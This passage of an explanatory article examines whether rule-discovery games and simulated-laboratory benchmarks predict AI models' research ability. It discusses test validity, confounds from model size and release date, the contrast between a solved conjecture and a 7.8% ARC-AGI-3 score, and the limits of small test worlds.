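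Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a small test of rule discovery, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player matches a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without notice. The average score on this and two other psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard tests. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, and the correlation is for the three tests combined, not the card test alone. A harder version of the card test correlated at only 0.24 with another test of switching between tasks. This is weak evidence of convergent validity, though ten models are too few to rule out a much stronger correlation.

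In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on a larger set of 474 games, in which the models had to identify something hidden by making queries. The ranking did not follow general capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.5 each won 74% of the games, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, won 65%, more than GPT-5.4 at 49%. The games may measure a separate ability, but the ranking could also reflect how much each model reasoned before answering. The selection of games may also have affected the ranking, because Fan and colleagues discarded games on which the differences between models looked suspicious.

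Rule-discovery tests don't always rank models in the same order either. GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but slightly lower on the first five levels of the WITNESS path puzzles. Some of the discrepancy between the two tests may come from the harnesses.

### What the common factor may be

A factor shared by many tests need not be a single ability. Larger models do better at almost everything, and Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor often just reflects model size. Kearns used results from a public leaderboard to build a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which then influence scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated capabilities predicted results on unfamiliar tests better than an existing method based on size and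 scores.

Release dates have a similar effect. If a comparison includes models from 2019 and 2025, the later ones will score higher on nearly any two tests, so the tests will appear to agree. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) grouped models by period and examined their scores on four static tests. The largest component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to confirm the change. If the change is real, a model's general capability is becoming less useful for predicting its score on any particular test.

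Epoch AI suggests that the common component may exist because one underlying ability improves performance on everything, or because developers are working on many separate abilities at once. It proposes checking whether scores on an unusual test that models have not trained on follow the common component. A private set of rule-discovery games would be a good candidate, though outsiders can't be sure what is unusual to a model without knowing its training data.

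No one appears to have published a study that isolates what rule-discovery scores add to general capability. Such a study could estimate

S = a + b·G + c·D + error

where *S* is a model's success at research tasks outside the test, *G* is its general capability measured by static tests, and *D* is its rule-discovery score. If *c* is close to zero, *D* adds nothing to a prediction based on *G*. If *D* has a moderate relation to *S* after allowing for *G* (a partial correlation of 0.4), a researcher would need about 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. The WITNESS results cover 18 models and DiG-bench covers eight in its basic harness. Closely related versions of one model would also add less evidence than unrelated models.

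The models should come from a short period and use comparable memory settings. Each should also play several times, because noise lowers correlations. The correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the correlation between two runs of the same test. If this is 0.6 for an interactive test and 0.95 for a static one, the two would show a correlation of only about 0.75 even if they measured exactly the same ability. Without repeated runs, a researcher could mistake this noise for a separate ability to discover rules.

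### A solved conjecture and a score of 7.8%

In July 2026, OpenAI contrasted two results from its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. According to the conjecture, every network that would stay connected if any one link were removed has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the loops around the six faces use every edge twice.

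The two tasks may require different abilities. A mathematician working on a conjecture already has the question and the rules of inference, and can check each step of a proof. In the games, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. Also, a solved conjecture is one outstanding success, while 7.8% is an average over 55 games, so an average over a fixed list of open problems would be a fairer comparison.

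OpenAI's other examples make it less likely that Sol was generally poor at interactive tasks. Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only the screen image and won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after Sol's training data ended. But both games include explanations of many of their rules, so they require less discovery than ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI said Sol scored low because the harness lost the model's earlier reasoning. But even with OpenAI's memory settings, Sol scored below the estimated human average on the public games, so the harness may not explain the whole shortfall. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in September supported OpenAI's explanation, but Astra is a different model, so its result doesn't show how much the harness lowered Sol's score.

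The score may also have reflected Sol's efficiency more than its ability to solve the levels, since ARC Prize counts actions. A model that completed every level with 3.6 times as many actions as people would score only about 7.7%, because the formula squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. According to OpenAI, models are not told how the test scores them, so Sol had little reason to save actions. But inefficiency alone can't explain the result, because OpenAI also saw Sol struggle to make progress.

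ARC Prize has claimed that novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation in its games are "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". Sol scored very low on the games but still solved an important research problem. This doesn't refute the claim, but it does make a low score poor evidence that a model can't make discoveries in mathematics. One model and one conjecture are not enough to estimate how well the scores predict research success in general.

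### Simulated laboratories

Tests that simulate science come closer to research. In ScienceWorld, an agent carries out experiments based on an elementary-school curriculum. It moves through rooms described in text, and cannot directly see what is in a closed container or the physical and chemical states of substances. DiscoveryWorld requires an agent to form a hypothesis, design an experiment, carry it out and analyse the results. In SciGym, an agent designs a series of experiments on simulated biological systems.

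Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) report scores on two of these tests in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*. They compared a plain agent, which alternated between reasoning and acting, with systems that had learned from earlier attempts at similar tasks. Their system, WorldAbduct, proposes hidden rules to explain those attempts, tests the rules with new experiments and stores the ones that pass.

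| System | ScienceWorld, tasks completed | DiscoveryWorld (easy), tasks completed | DiscoveryWorld, average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 25.0% | 43.8% | 62.0 |
| WorldEvolver | 70.0% | 87.5% | 32.5 |
| WorldAbduct | 71.7% | 93.8% | 22.7 |

The learning systems did much better, but they had already practised on tasks of the same types. Their scores therefore partly measure how well they reused rules they had found earlier, while the plain agent had to start afresh. The two learning systems differed negligibly, by one of 60 test tasks in ScienceWorld and apparently one of 16 in DiscoveryWorld. No comparable SciGym scores seem to be available for current frontier models.

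In *CausalGame* (2026), agents design experiments, collect observations, and submit a solution with a report explaining it. The game adds misleading data through hidden bias and confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. For example, if a gardener gives fertiliser mainly to plants in sunny spots, those plants may grow faster because of the sun. An agent that only looks for patterns would credit the fertiliser, and more observations of the same garden would make it more confident in the mistake.

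The best of 30 agents in *CausalGame* achieved a survival rate of 68.0%, a fairly good result compared with the calculated best possible rate of 78% to 85%. However, only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning, and the paper attributes some satisfactory results to luck. The reports could understate what some agents understood, because an agent may have used the right cause without explaining it well.

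Gao and colleagues also tested agents on simulated company workflows with hidden rules. Assigning a piece of equipment to someone, for instance, could silently change its priority and make a later transfer break company policy. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, their full system safely completed 75% of 20 test tasks, compared with 40% without its stored hidden rules.

In one of these workflows, the agent first guessed that the software automatically raised the recorded cost of items above $10,000. It then tested cheaper items, which should have been unaffected if that were right, and found that the software changed their costs too. This was a negative test of a hypothesis that was too narrow, the kind that Wason's students neglected. The example shows that this skill can be useful outside puzzles, but not that a model's score on puzzles predicts how well it will use the skill at work.

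### What short rule games leave out

Researchers have to choose a question to investigate, but in a game the designer has already chosen one and usually made sure it has an answer. A scientist may spend years on a question that turns out to be badly posed or too hard for the available methods. Knowing when to give up on such a question is part of research, but a test made only of solvable games doesn't measure it.

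Games also tend to have perfect instruments. In Wason's task, the experimenter's answer was always correct, so one contradiction was enough to reject a hypothesis. Suppose instead that one answer in ten is wrong, and a player is 95% sure of a hypothesis. The only alternative predicts the opposite answer to the next trial. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, the player's confidence should be

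0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

so the hypothesis is still more likely than not. If the player repeats the trial and gets the same contradiction from an independent reading, confidence should fall to about 19%. Repeating a trial is wasteful when the answers are always right, but it is a sensible habit in a real laboratory. A model that has learned never to repeat itself in games could therefore do worse at research.

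Fan and colleagues tested a mild form of this problem. In some games, the program answered the model's second query incorrectly and gave the correction on the next turn. This reduced success much more than adding irrelevant text or changing the game's theme did. Researchers rarely get such corrections from real instruments, so recovery was probably easier in these games than it would be in a laboratory.

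A game's program can check a player's answer because it contains the true rule. Scientists have no known rule to check against, so they have to judge whether an explanation is good enough, and they may need to invent a concept or a measuring device before they can state it. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge that finding the rules of a game is "only one kind of discovery".

### The case for small worlds

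Battleday and colleagues nonetheless prefer small worlds because failures are easier to explain there. An agent that fails in DiscoveryWorld may lack scientific knowledge or be unable to discover anything new. In DiG-bench, the rules-given control helps separate failures to find the rules from failures to use them. No one can run the same control on an unsolved scientific problem. Even in a realistic simulation, the relevant rules may take many pages to explain, and a model could fail to use them for reasons unrelated to discovery.

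Fan and colleagues similarly built their games from sets, sequences, trees and graphs so that a model could not fail because it lacked some fact about the world. They also rewrote games in realistic settings without changing the hidden structure or the correct solution, for example by turning the points of a network into patients who had been in contact. The models did moderately but consistently worse on these versions. A score on the abstract games may therefore slightly overstate how well a model reasons about the same problem in a realistic setting. The drop would have been hard to interpret if the realistic versions had also required medical knowledge.

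These are good reasons to use small worlds for diagnosing failures, but they don't establish that the scores predict research success. A laboratory manager choosing between two models would learn more from testing them on past research problems whose answers weren't in their training data. If one model failed, small games could help the manager find out why.

Designers could also connect the two kinds of test by adding one difficulty at a time to the same hidden rule. One version might return a wrong observation every tenth time, another might include a confounding factor, and a third might make the player choose which of several effects to explain. If a model's score fell sharply in only one version, the designer would know which difficulty caused the drop. Comparing each version's scores with success on real research problems would then show which difficulties a test needs to predict that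 success.
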